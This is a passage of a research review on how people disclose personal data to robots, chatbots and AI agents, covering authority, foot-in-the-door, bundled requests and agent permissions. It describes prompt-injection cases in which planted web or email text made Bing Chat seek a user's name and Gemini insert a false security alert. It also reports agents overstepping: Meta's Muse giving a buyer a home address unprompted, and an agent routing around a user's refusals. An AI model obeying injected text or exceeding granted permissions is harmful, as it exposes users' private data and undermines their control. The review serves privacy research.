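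The study was qualitative and had no comparison call from a stranger, so it can't show how much the voice or the number contributed. It also provides little evidence about rank, since a friend or cousin normally has none. It is still relevant to assistants because opening a familiar app is rather like seeing a familiar number on the screen. The codeword would be less useful with an assistant, which is genuine even when somebody else supplied its question.

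### Robots that ask questions and give orders

Before chatbots were widespread, researchers used robots to study how people respond to requests from machines. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) had a humanoid robot called iCub ask 61 adults in Italy about their private lives, including their date of birth, their employer's name and the names of their siblings and pets. Many of the questions resembled those that websites ask before letting users reset their passwords.

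Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, reports that 92% of participants answered every question the robot asked, and three people declined to answer a few. The robot asked its questions before a treasure-hunt game that the researchers designed to build trust, so the game can't explain the result. Neither a low score on a questionnaire about susceptibility to social engineering nor a negative attitude to robots seemed to protect people.

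People can disclose a lot to a requester that has no authority of its own, as they did here. The iCub robot looks like a child, and participants on average put its age at under 12. They rated the questions as unintrusive and said they would have given a person much the same answers, but the experiment had no human interviewer for comparison, and the researchers did not verify the answers. Participants had also signed a consent form that promised confidentiality, so they may have trusted the laboratory more than the robot.

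Five participants said they felt more open with the robot because a machine could not judge them or have hidden motives. But an experimenter outside the room controlled the timing of its lines, and the purpose of the conversation was to see what participants would reveal.

Another experiment in the thesis gave a robot the standing of Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known Japanese professor. The robot was a lifelike copy of him, and participants learned about his achievements before meeting it. They had come to assess the robot as a teacher. During the lesson it made 14 requests, starting with a request to sit down and becoming steadily less appropriate. The experimenter had forbidden participants to take photographs or go behind a curtain, and the robot asked them to do both. It later asked them to delete recordings, shred confidential documents and keep all this secret from the experimenter.

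Aroyo scored obedience by how quickly people complied. A participant earned full marks for obeying the first request, about two-thirds for the second and one-third for the third. The 16 participants in the analysis averaged 90.1% for requests the group considered appropriate and 74.9% for those it considered inappropriate. Judging appropriateness by each participant's own view instead gave scores of 88.7% and 82.1%, and the difference was no longer significant. People were evidently willing to do things they thought were wrong or at least odd.

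It is much less clear that the professor's standing was the reason, because no participants received the same requests from an unknown android or a human teacher. Participants may also have assumed that nobody in a university study would let them do real damage, which is the usual objection to Milgram's work.

Aroyo also reviews earlier experiments, not all of which show obedience. In one, participants tended to follow a robot's unimportant requests but not its important ones. In another, 90% threw away letters when a robot asked them to, and all of them logged in to someone else's laptop with a password the robot supplied.

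A small field trial suggests that a recognisable role can matter more than rank. *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which a robot beside a secured door in Ghent asked passers-by to let it in. Staff had strict instructions to admit nobody. People let the robot through in 40% of 20 encounters when it had no particular role, and in all of about a dozen encounters when it carried a pizza at lunchtime. A pizza courier has no authority over anyone in an office building, but people understand why one is at the door. The pizza also gave the robot a reason for not opening the door itself, so the role may not account for the whole difference.

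Wolfert and colleagues also had a robot chat with five people, and obtained about one item of personal information per minute. In a third trial, all four participants plugged an unknown USB stick into a computer at the robot's request. The researchers warn that the robot may have been a proxy for the experimenter's authority. The same could be true of most laboratory studies with robots, which would make their compliance rates a poor guide to what happens at home.

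People also seem to trust a machine's expertise in some areas more than others. Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015), in *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, let 56 adults change their answers to match those of the robot iCub, and they did so more often on functional questions than on social ones. The few who followed the robot on social questions followed it less on functional ones, so trust in one area did not extend to the other. If chatbots are similar, a user who relies on an assistant for tax rules may not accept its view of what to tell an employer.

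People may use the setting to decide what a machine is entitled to ask. In *Evaluating Peoples Perception of Trust and Privacy based on Robots Appearance*, participants considered showing their identity documents to a robot and letting it photograph them. The context helped them infer the robot's role and judge how sensitive the information was.

### Job titles for AI

An operator can give an assistant a more senior title without changing anything else about it. *Let me transfer you to our AI-based manager* (Jeon, 2022) tested the effect of such a title in three customer service experiments. People rated an AI "manager" as more likeable, knowledgeable and trustworthy than either an AI "representative" or a human manager. They responded better to the AI manager when an AI representative, rather than a human, had transferred them to it. The title also increased customers' satisfaction and their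 intention to buy what the AI recommended.

The experiments measured ratings and intentions, not behaviour, and nobody had to reveal anything sensitive. A title that makes an assistant seem knowledgeable might increase disclosure when the user wants expert help, but a manager who asks for a customer's medical history could just as well arouse suspicion.

More recent work measured behaviour, although the behaviour was checking documents rather than disclosing information. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,261 managers in finance and human resources to review documents with deliberate errors. The researchers described identical documents as the work of an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee.

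On average, labelling the document's source an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool" made no detectable difference. But 23% of the managers worked for organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, and these managers caught 16% fewer errors under the "AI employee" label. They also held themselves less accountable for the work and the AI more accountable. HRD's trade-press report *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* says that managers review an AI's work less carefully as soon as they think of it as a coworker. The experiment supports this only for organisations that already listed AI agents on their charts.

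That condition matters for requests too. It suggests that a title has little influence unless an institution backs it, which would fit the success of the payroll calls in Arizona. However, the same managers were 44% more likely to ask for further review, so they were not simply deferring to the AI. They may have felt that checking was somebody else's job. An employee could make a similar mistake by assuming that the company has already approved whatever its assistant asks.

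### When an assistant passes on someone else's request

A fraudster who claims authority on the phone has to keep up a false identity. Prompt injection can make this unnecessary, because an honest assistant may repeat the attacker's false warning or question as if it were its own. The message then carries whatever authority the assistant has with the user.

In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that a web page containing planted instructions could make Microsoft's Bing Chat try to get a user's real name. In July 2025, 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems, published a case in which instructions hidden in an email made Google's Gemini include a false security alert and a phone number in its summary of the email. Google said it had no evidence of attackers using the method. Neither demonstration measured how many users would have been deceived,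 and both products have changed since they were tested.

A relayed request would probably be more persuasive than the original. The financial organisation's phishing emails contained small language errors and came from a misspelt address, and about 22% of employees reported them. An assistant's summary would normally correct the errors and might leave out the address, so the emails' warning would reach the user in the same fluent style as the assistant's accurate answers. If the employer provides the assistant, the warning also seems to come from inside the institution.

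However, users who trust an assistant to summarise email may not regard it as an expert on security, just as iCub's influence varied with the type of question. A request for a passcode would also seem out of place in an email summary. An assistant can avoid lending its own authority to a request by saying where the request came from. If it says "This email asks you to call a number" rather than "You should call this number", the user can judge the email instead of relying on the assistant.

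The prediction is that **users will disclose a targeted item more often when an assistant presents a request from an outside document as its own than when it names the document as the source.** Researchers could test this by giving each consenting participant a simulated inbox and a private study code. For two groups, the assistant's summary of an email would ask for the code, but only one group's summary would name the email as the source. The researchers would count how many people in each group entered the correct code. A third group could read the email without an assistant, to show whether the assistant adds to the effect of the attacker's own message. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, the study would need about 290 people per group, roughly five times as many as in the office-key experiment. Participants might trust the laboratory and disclose a study code more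 readily than a real password, but this should affect all the groups. The prediction would be wrong if a study of that size found that naming the source made no difference or increased disclosure.

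## Small requests before large ones

Foot-in-the-door means making a small request first so that people are more likely to grant a larger one later. A web service does this, deliberately or not, when it asks for an email address at sign-up and a phone number a week later. In the pretext studies, the sensitivity of an item had a very large effect on whether people gave it away, so a technique that weakens their reluctance to share sensitive items would help a fraudster. There is strong evidence that foot-in-the-door works for favours to good causes, but much less evidence that it works for personal data.

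### Household soap and a lawn sign

The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the original experiments in 1966. In one of them, a caller from a supposed consumer group telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soap they used at home. Three days later, the caller rang back and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through the cupboards to list household products. Of the 36 women in this group, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of the 36 women who heard only the large request.

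Two more groups of 36 helped to narrow down the cause. In one, the caller asked the women whether they would answer the questions but never asked them, and 33.3% later accepted the visit. In the other, the caller only described the organisation, and 27.8% accepted. With groups this small, neither rate is clearly different from 22.2%. Familiarity with the caller was probably not enough, and carrying out the first request seems to have mattered.

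In the other experiment, a visitor went from door to door and asked residents either to display a small sign or to sign a petition. The subject was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person, claiming to represent a different organisation, asked to put a large, badly lettered sign about careful driving on residents' front lawns. Only 16.7% of residents who had not had the earlier visit agreed. The rate was 76.0% among those first asked to display a small sign about driving, and about 48% in each of the three groups whose first request differed from the second in subject, type or both.

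The 48% result is more surprising because signing a stranger's petition about natural beauty made people almost three times as likely to accept an ugly sign about driving from a different stranger. Each group had only 19 to 25 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

According to self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes partly by observing their own behavior. Someone who signs a petition may conclude that they are public-spirited, and then act that way when the next request comes.

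The consistency explanation is that people want their later behaviour to match their earlier behaviour, either for their own satisfaction or to look reliable to the requester. It doesn't require them to see themselves differently.

Habituation is a simpler mechanism, in which a question on a touchy subject is less startling the next time it is asked. Fleming, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, call this desensitisation and note that people also tend to find repeated statements more valid.

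These explanations often predict the same result, but they come apart when something unusual happens to the first request.

| Explanation | The target refused the first request | The requester paid for the first request | Someone else made the first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Later compliance falls | Little or no effect | The effect remains |
| Consistency | Later compliance falls | The effect is weaker | The effect is weaker if people mainly want to look consistent to the requester |
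| Habituation | Later compliance may still rise | The effect remains | The effect remains if the requests are similar |

Payment matters in the self-perception explanation because it gives people another reason for what they did. Someone who answered questions for money learns nothing from it about how helpful they are. Payment matters in the consistency explanation because someone who was paid last time can expect payment again without being inconsistent.

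The older evidence fits self-perception fairly well. In 1975, Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham reported that people who first received a request so large that most refused it agreed less often to a moderate request from a different organisation. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues reported in 1979 that paying people for a short interview removed the interview's effect on their willingness to give a longer one. In the lawn-sign experiment, the small request increased agreement to the large one even though a different person made the large request.

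No single explanation covers all the results. In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) reviewed the experiments and several meta-analyses and identified six processes that a small request can set off: self-perception, consistency, commitment, conformity, people's explanations of why they agreed, and reactance, which is the urge to resist pressure. Some of these raise compliance and others lower it, which is Burger's explanation for why the technique failed or backfired in some experiments.

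According to Burger, the technique works best when people carry out the first request, when doing so takes some effort, and when the later request continues the earlier one. It is most likely to backfire when the same person makes an unrelated request straight away, because the target may feel that they have done their share. An assistant makes all its requests itself and with almost no delay, which would make the technique less likely to work. However, its questions usually continue the same task, so they are closer to the conditions in which the technique works best.

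### How large the effect is

Meta-analyses from the 1980s put the average foot-in-the-door effect at an r of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, which is small by convention. A recent estimate for prosocial requests, such as donating or volunteering, is somewhat larger. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 217 effects from experiments with 31,242 people on whether one good deed leads to another. In its foot-in-the-door studies, the effect was 0.44 in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.59. That corresponds to an r of about 0.21. If average compliance were 50%, about 39% of people would agree without the small request and 61% with it.

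Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable tendency towards further good behaviour in the other kinds of experiment, which typically had people perform, recall or imagine a good deed. Self-perception doesn't easily explain this, because if people become more helpful because they have seen themselves being helpful, it shouldn't matter much whether someone asked them to be. Ferguson and colleagues say existing theories don't readily explain the pattern.

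The analysis excluded foot-in-the-door studies with morally neutral requests, such as taking part in market research, so it can't show whether the technique works only for good causes. Most requests for personal data, such as a website's request for a phone number, are neutral in this sense.

The technique doesn't need a human requester. Gueguen and Jacob (2001), in *Fund-Raising on the Web*, invited 1,008 people from email lists to a humanitarian organisation's website. The only difference between the two groups was whether they saw a petition before the donation page or went straight to it. According to Fleming and colleagues, 4.9% of those who saw the petition donated, compared with 1.6% of the rest. The petition tripled the donation rate, but the gap is only 3.3 percentage points, equivalent to an r of about 0.09.

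### When the large request comes first

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. The requester makes an excessive request, expects the target to refuse it, and then asks for something smaller that looks like a concession. In the classic experiment, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to spend two hours a week for two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to accompany a group of young offenders on a single trip to the zoo. Half agreed, compared with 16.7% of students who were asked only about the trip.

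The usual explanation for the door-in-the-face effect is reciprocity: the requester has given way, so the target feels obliged to do the same. If so, the effect should require the same person to make both requests, and in a follow-up experiment by Cialdini's team it disappeared when a different person made the smaller one. In the Palo Alto study, the foot-in-the-door effect occurred even though different people made the two requests.

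Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated Cialdini's procedure on another continent and found similar compliance rates (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*). Turning down the extreme request raised compliance more than first hearing a similarly small request, which supports reciprocity, rather than mere exposure to an earlier request, as the explanation.

Across all studies, the effect is modest. A 2012 meta-analysis separated verbal compliance (saying yes) from behavioural compliance (doing what was agreed). The effect was r = 0.126 for verbal compliance across 78 comparisons, and 0.052 for behavioural compliance across 39 comparisons, which was not statistically significant. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) covers more studies and reports effects of 0.14 for verbal compliance and 0.08 for behavioural compliance, both significant.

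Neither figure is clearly the better guide to disclosure, so a reasonable guess would lie somewhere between them. Disclosure in a chat resembles verbal compliance because telling someone a fact is a single act, and a person can't agree to it and then fail to turn up later. But answering also requires giving something up, as volunteering does and saying yes on the phone doesn't.

An assistant could use the technique by asking for a user's full medical history and then settling for a list of current medicines. This seems riskier than foot-in-the-door for collecting personal data, because the opening request has to be large enough for people to refuse, and an intrusive question may put the user on guard. A user at a keyboard also has less reason than a person on a doorstep to feel they owe the requester a concession.

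### Asking for the same data twice

Fleming and colleagues set out to test the foot-in-the-door technique with personal data. They had 27 people at a British university answer up to 67 questions online, on subjects from height to sexual fantasies. A few days later, in a laboratory, participants chose how many of their answers to sell. The researchers said they would post the sold answers on a website for two weeks, but they never did. Each answer sold increased the participant's chance of winning £5. The list ran from least to most intrusive, and each participant's round ended the first time they refused to sell an answer.

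Participants sold 38.7 items on average. They then made the same kind of decision for a stranger. When they decided about their own data again, for another two weeks of publication and another £5 prize, they sold an average of 43.0 items. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but Cohen's d was only about 0.2 because participants varied widely.

The initial request was as large as the later one, so the study tests repetition more than escalation. It also lacked a comparison group that faced the decision only once, after the same amount of time in the laboratory. People may have sold more because of the earlier request, because they had grown comfortable with the setting, or because handling a stranger's data made their own seem less valuable.

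An online follow-up with 132 students found a smaller rise, from 25.3 to 27.8 of 70 items. The sales were hypothetical, which removed any motive to lie but also any risk. Of the 132 students, 104 gave the same answer both times, 18 sold more and 10 sold less. That split could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19). The overall average rose because the 18 sold an average of 24 more items, while the 10 sold only about 10 fewer. Such big jumps might reflect a real change of mind, but a few participants may have misread the question in one round.

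Fleming and colleagues also measured concern about privacy before and after. It did not fall, and if anything it rose slightly. They take this as a partial explanation for the "privacy paradox", the common finding that people say they care about privacy but disclose a lot anyway. If self-perception were the cause, people who had just sold their data should have come to see themselves as less private, and a reward should have weakened any effect of the first sale. Neither seems to have happened, which makes habituation or consistency more plausible in this case.

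Another experiment on repetition found no effect. *The Effect of Repeated Login Prompts on Phishing Susceptibility* (Snyder, Kanich and Reiter, 2016) tested the hypothesis that people who constantly retype passwords stop checking where they type them. The researchers installed a browser extension on the computers of students and staff at the University of Illinois at Chicago. The extension logged a randomly chosen group out of eight popular sites about every two days. After two months, everyone received an email with a link to a fake university login page. In the control group, 17 of 43 people entered a password, compared with 18 of 46 in the group with extra logins, or about 39% in each.

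This is weak evidence against habituation. The extension barely changed how often people typed passwords. Over the two months, the control group averaged 32.9 passwords on the eight sites and the other group averaged 35.6, while participants typed about 186 across all websites. With groups of this size, the true difference in compliance could have been as much as 20 percentage points in either direction. The extra prompts came from Facebook, Google and similar sites rather than from the university, so the experiment didn't test whether repeated questions from one requester make people less resistant to that requester.

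### Whether to start with the easy questions

The best field evidence on escalation comes from sign-up forms. *Foot-in-the-door Mechanisms for Increasing Information Disclosure Online* (Ilany-Tzur and Fink, 2026) reports two field experiments, one with a financial technology company and one in a Facebook community for university alumni. Asking for items in ascending order of intrusiveness significantly increased disclosure, as did spreading them over several pages. (The journal's web page credits the article to Wu, Wu and colleagues, apparently by mistake.)

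Ben-Gurion University identifies the company as Rewire, an online bank in Tel Aviv, and reports that the form asked 2,504 users for their country, full name, phone number and email address. Ascending order raised sign-ups by 35% and multiple pages raised them by 55%. The university's account omits the underlying rates, so the 35% could mean a rise from 20% to 27% or from 60% to 81%.

The page effect may have little to do with commitment. A single page shows people everything the company wants before they type anything. With several pages, they discover the phone number field only after giving their name, and by then it may seem a waste to stop. All four items are also fairly ordinary, and people who want a bank account expect to supply them.

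In a well-known earlier paper, *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011) found the opposite effect of order. People revealed more in a survey that began with the most intrusive questions than in one that built up to them. The researchers attribute this to contrast, because a moderately intrusive question seems mild after a very intrusive one but shocking after a string of bland ones. A further experiment supported this explanation by showing that order changed how intrusive people judged the questions to be.

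On the surface, this resembles door-in-the-face, but nobody has to refuse anything for it to work and the requester makes no concession.

The most direct test of the disagreement favours starting with the easy questions. Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure decisions*, asked 1,276 people in the UK 18 questions on topics that included drug use, sexual preferences and medical conditions. Participants could decline any question. They answered 93.9% of the questions in ascending order, 91.4% in random order and 89.8% in descending order. The response rate was significantly higher in ascending order than in either of the other two, which did not differ significantly.

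The gap between ascending and descending order is about 4 percentage points, or less than one question out of 18. Almost everyone answered almost every question, so there was little room for order to matter. The overall percentage also doesn't show which questions people skipped, so a requester who wants only the most sensitive answer can't tell from it whether asking less sensitive questions first helps.

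One possible reason for the conflict with Acquisti and colleagues is that people tend to finish surveys but can abandon a sign-up form. If an intrusive first question makes them leave, the company loses their answers to every later question. This might explain the bank's results, but it can't explain those of Themistocleous and colleagues, who also ran a survey and excluded incomplete responses from the analysis.

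Privacy reminders may be a better explanation. Acquisti and colleagues found that the effect of order changed when they raised privacy concerns first. Themistocleous and colleagues told participants that the questions came from a company whose main activity was acquiring personal information, and reminded them that they could decline. People who are already thinking about privacy may have less need to judge each question against the one before.

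The two teams also measured different things. Acquisti and colleagues measured whether people admitted to sensitive behaviour, so a false denial counted as holding back, whereas in the newer study it counted as an answer. Building up slowly might keep people answering without making them more honest.

Themistocleous and colleagues suggest that people who refuse an invasive question at the start keep refusing, even when the questions get easier. Self-perception and consistency theories both predict this. Their interpretation is plausible, although asking questions from most to least invasive did not do significantly worse than asking them in random order.

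The sign-up form is probably the closer model for conversations, because an assistant normally reveals its questions one at a time and the user can leave at any point. But contrast could still work against a requester who goes straight from small talk to asking for a bank balance.

### A chatbot that asks for feedback

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, tested the foot-in-the-door technique with a chatbot making the requests. Participants in Germany asked a banking chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. At the end, the chatbot asked them to fill in a questionnaire that would take five to seven minutes. It first asked some participants for a quick rating from one to five stars.

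The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed. The more human version had a name, made small talk and responded to how the user was feeling.

| Chatbot | Agreed without the star rating | Agreed after the star rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
| Human-like | 84% | 95% |

The small request raised the odds of agreement by a factor of 2.5, and the human-like style raised them by a factor of 4. The effect of the small request did not depend significantly on how much social presence users felt, so Adam and colleagues attribute it to people's wish to be consistent with themselves rather than to look consistent to the chatbot. If that is right, an assistant doesn't have to seem like a person for the technique to work.

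However, the researchers excluded 22 people who declined to give a star rating, which is a lot when only 153 participants remained. Such exclusions are common in foot-in-the-door research, but they remove uncooperative people from only one side of the comparison. Suppose about half of the participants had received the small request before these exclusions. The two groups would then have had equal compliance rates if 8 of the 22 had agreed to the questionnaire. If fewer had agreed, asking for the star rating would have lowered compliance overall. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that people who grant a chatbot's small request tend to grant the larger one, but rather poor evidence that the small request increases compliance.

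Giving feedback also takes only a few minutes, like letting someone use a photocopier, whereas people can't take back private data once they share it. Most people were willing to give feedback even without the star rating, but almost nobody at Irvine gave a caller their social security number. The conversation stopped as soon as participants answered yes or no, so nobody filled in the questionnaire, and the rates measure only verbal compliance. The structure does carry over, since a chatbot made both requests in the same conversation and the larger one continued the smaller.

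Adam and Benlian (2024), in *From web forms to chatbots*, measured something closer to private data, which was whether website users gave their email addresses. In a field experiment with 386 people and an online experiment with 182, users disclosed more when the site asked for information through a conversation instead of a form. Conversations differ from forms in several ways, including friendliness, so the result can't be attributed to small requests alone. An email address was also the easiest item for the Irvine callers to obtain.

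### Long conversations with an assistant

Long conversations give an assistant many chances to escalate its requests. In longer chats, Mollaeefar and colleagues found most private disclosures near the end. The foot-in-the-door effect could partly explain this, but so could tasks that require more detail as they go on.

Unlike the requesters in most of these experiments, assistants give users something in return for their early answers. Someone who tells a tax assistant their marital status does it to get their tax return right, so they have no reason to conclude that they are an open person. The self-perception explanation therefore predicts a weak effect, and the consistency explanation probably does too. The habituation explanation predicts that the effect survives, because the tenth personal question is less startling than the first, regardless of why the user answered the earlier ones.

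An assistant's memory could extend the process over weeks, and the lawn-sign experiment still showed a large effect after a fortnight.

The likely effect is small, judging by the 4-point difference between question orders and the modest changes in the repetition studies. Contrast might even reverse it if the last question is much more intrusive than the others. On balance, the evidence suggests that **users will disclose a sensitive item more often after an assistant has asked them a series of milder personal questions than after an equally long conversation without such questions.**

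Researchers could test this by having consenting participants plan a household budget with an assistant. The assistant would ask one group five increasingly sensitive personal questions, then ask for the exact balance of their savings. It would ask another group five questions about the layout and purpose of the budget, then make the same request. Participants would confirm their balance beforehand through a separate, secure process, so that the researchers could count only true answers. Keeping the conversations the same length would rule out tiredness and general familiarity with the assistant as explanations.

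The analysis should include everyone the assistant asked, including people who refused one of the milder questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in disclosure from 30% to 40%, the study would need about 360 people per group. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would require about 1,400 per group. The prediction would be wrong if a study of that larger size found that the milder questions made no difference or reduced disclosure. A clear reduction would support the contrast explanation.

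## Requests bundled with other items, services or permissions

Request bundling means placing a sensitive request inside a set of harmless items, a service or a package of permissions, instead of leading up to it with milder questions. The term is not standard in fraud research, and most of the relevant experiments studied web forms, consent pop-ups and apps.

Requests can be bundled in three ways. A form may mix a sensitive item with harmless ones and let people skip any of them. A requester may give help and then ask for something, as Adam and colleagues' banking chatbot did when it answered a question about a debit card and then asked for feedback. Or an app may ask for several permissions that people must accept or refuse as a whole. Requests that follow help probably work mainly through reciprocation, which van der Kleij and colleagues linked to disclosure, so the evidence on bundling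 itself concerns forms and permissions.

Bundling could increase disclosure because people make one decision instead of several and so give less attention to the sensitive item. The harmless items might also make the whole set look harmless, or people might think they would lose the service if they refused one item.

### Optional fields on a web form

People often fill in fields they know they can leave blank. In *The privacy economics of voluntary over-disclosure in Web forms*, Preibusch, Krol and Beresford (2012) recruited 1,500 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to fill in a web form. The form had ten optional questions and two check questions, and the researchers paid participants no matter which questions they left blank.

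About 87% of participants described the weather and named their favourite colour, while 57% gave their full date of birth (68% including partial dates). Ten times as many people filled in every optional field as filled in none. Few had misunderstood, since 93% recalled that the questions were optional. Computer Weekly's *Web surfers keen to compromise own privacy, study finds* reports that many participants attributed their answers to habit, and that some could not remember entering the data.

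The researchers also tested whether the harmless questions affected answers to the others. Participants who had to answer the questions about the weather and their favourite colour were less likely to give their date of birth than those who could skip everything (p < 0.02). Participants who received an extra 25 cents for answering the same two questions were more likely to give their date of birth (p < 0.001), although the bonus did not depend on doing so. Doubling the basic payment from 25 to 50 cents had no significant effect on whether participants gave their date of birth, so the money alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

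One possible explanation is that when two fields are marked as compulsory, people infer that the rest are unnecessary. If so, a requester gains little from harmless items that people feel forced to supply.

Preibusch and colleagues also report that people who were required to give the two harmless items filled in 1.3 fewer fields than people who gave them voluntarily. The effect of the requirement is probably smaller than that, because people who volunteer harmless details are likely to be more forthcoming in general.

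More importantly, nobody received a form that asked only for a date of birth, so the experiment can't show whether the harmless questions raised disclosure. They might even have lowered it, since Acquisti and colleagues found a contrast effect in which bland questions made an intrusive one more jarring. Malheiros, Preibusch and Sasse also point out that people may withdraw altogether from a data request they find unappealing, so adding a sensitive question can lose the requester the answers to the harmless ones.

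### One decision in place of several

*Counteracting the Negative Effect of Form Auto-completion on the Privacy Calculus* (Knijnenburg, Kobsa and Jin, 2013) is the most direct test of whether people become less selective when one decision covers several disclosures. It compared a traditional tool for filling in web forms automatically with two that gave users more control. People normally weigh the benefits and risks of each disclosure, so they tell different websites different things. Users of the traditional tool stopped doing this, but users of the other two did it. Since users could presumably still delete an entry, the effect seems to come from the effort of choosing rather than a penalty for refusing.

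Consent pop-ups on websites provide similar evidence. In 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues published a field experiment with 40 people. Showing more detailed choices on the first page of the pop-up reduced consent by 8 to 20 percentage points, and removing the refuse button from that page increased consent by 22 or 23 points. The sample was small, and many people click on such pop-ups only to get rid of them.

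Early Android phones listed an app's permissions at installation, and users had to accept the whole list to get the app. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported that only 17% of users paid attention to the list while installing an app. This shows that bundled requests may get little scrutiny, but not how many users would have refused a permission if the phone had asked for it separately.

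Europe's General Data Protection Regulation restricts bundled consent for much the same reason. It requires consent to be specific and freely given. If one "yes" covers several uses of someone's data, it doesn't show which of them the person wanted. If refusing means losing a service that didn't need the data, the person had little real choice. Under the regulation's preamble, consent is therefore presumed not to be free when people can't agree separately to different uses, where separate consent would be appropriate. Some packages are still allowed, because a company can process the data it needs to fulfil a contract without asking for consent.

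### The price of refusing

People will give up more data to save even a small amount of money. *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy* (Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could buy real DVDs from two online stores, one of which required more sensitive data. Almost all buyers chose that store when it was one euro cheaper. When prices were equal, buyers chose the two stores equally often, which suggests that many either didn't notice the difference in data requirements or didn't care.

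A later study found more concern for privacy, with more than 80% of consumers choosing the company that collected less data when doing so cost nothing, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge. Neither result isolates the effect of bundling, because both stores required data as part of the purchase, and buyers could only choose between the two packages.

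Fear of losing a service may contribute to over-disclosure, but it can't be the whole explanation, since most participants in the web form experiment knew they could skip questions. Among those who had not read the instructions, 87% gave a date of birth, compared with 67% of those who had (both rates seem to include partial dates). This is only weak evidence that fear contributes, because people who skip instructions may also be hasty in other ways. I know of no experiment that varies what people believe they will lose by refusing while keeping the requested items and the number of decisions the same.

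### How people give agents access to data

People often give an AI agent more data than it needs, even when they decide item by item. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 US adults to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task did not require, and every question came with a warning that this might happen. Even so, 97% of participants approved at least one unneeded item.

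Participants had separately selected the data they thought each task required. They shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they had thought it necessary, and about 38% of the time when they had not. The researchers take the 78% as a sign that many users believe an agent even when it is wrong, but it could equally reflect the participants' own mistakes, since they had made the selection themselves. Participants shared no real data, so the exact rates may not apply to actual use.

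People also tire of being asked about every item separately. According to *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), saving a rule for each approved action helps little, because an agent's later requests often differ slightly, such as in a file name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The sample includes only reports of problems, so it can't show how common this is among all users.

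Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. One refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. A long series of separate requests can therefore end with the user granting a standing permission, which bundles together every request the agent might make later.

### When an assistant doesn't need to ask

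An assistant with access to a user's accounts can obtain information without asking for it. OpenAI's Dots are agents that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that in December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots from $100-a-month subscribers to $20-a-month subscribers and to Europe. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

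Connecting an account can disclose far more than any plausible list of questions. In Sataua (2026), *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, University of Toronto professor Ebrahim Bagheri points out that an agent with access to a credit card immediately has every past transaction. The user can withdraw the access later but can't take back what the agent has already seen. Some of the information also belongs to other people. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions when it sends dinner invitations.

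Requests to connect accounts often bundle permissions. *OAuthHub* (2026) notes that services commonly require users to grant every permission at the start. For example, Zoom asks for both read and write access to a Google calendar at installation, although it doesn't need write access until the user first creates an event through Zoom.

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, learned that Meta's Muse had arranged for a buyer to visit his home without his knowledge. Robb had let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent a message saying that Robb was there. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb attributes this to a standing setting for Marketplace messages and had expected Muse to ask again before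 any visit. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote soon afterwards that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. Reusing permissions is risky even without a malfunction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an evaluation with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case could be wrong for a later one.

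Both companies have safeguards. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* describes a separate system that distinguishes reading from writing, limits how long permissions last and asks the user before anything consequential. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sharing sensitive personal information among the actions that may need extra review. These checks mainly cover what the agent does or sends to others. They do less to limit what the assistant itself learns, because it can learn a great deal from reading alone.

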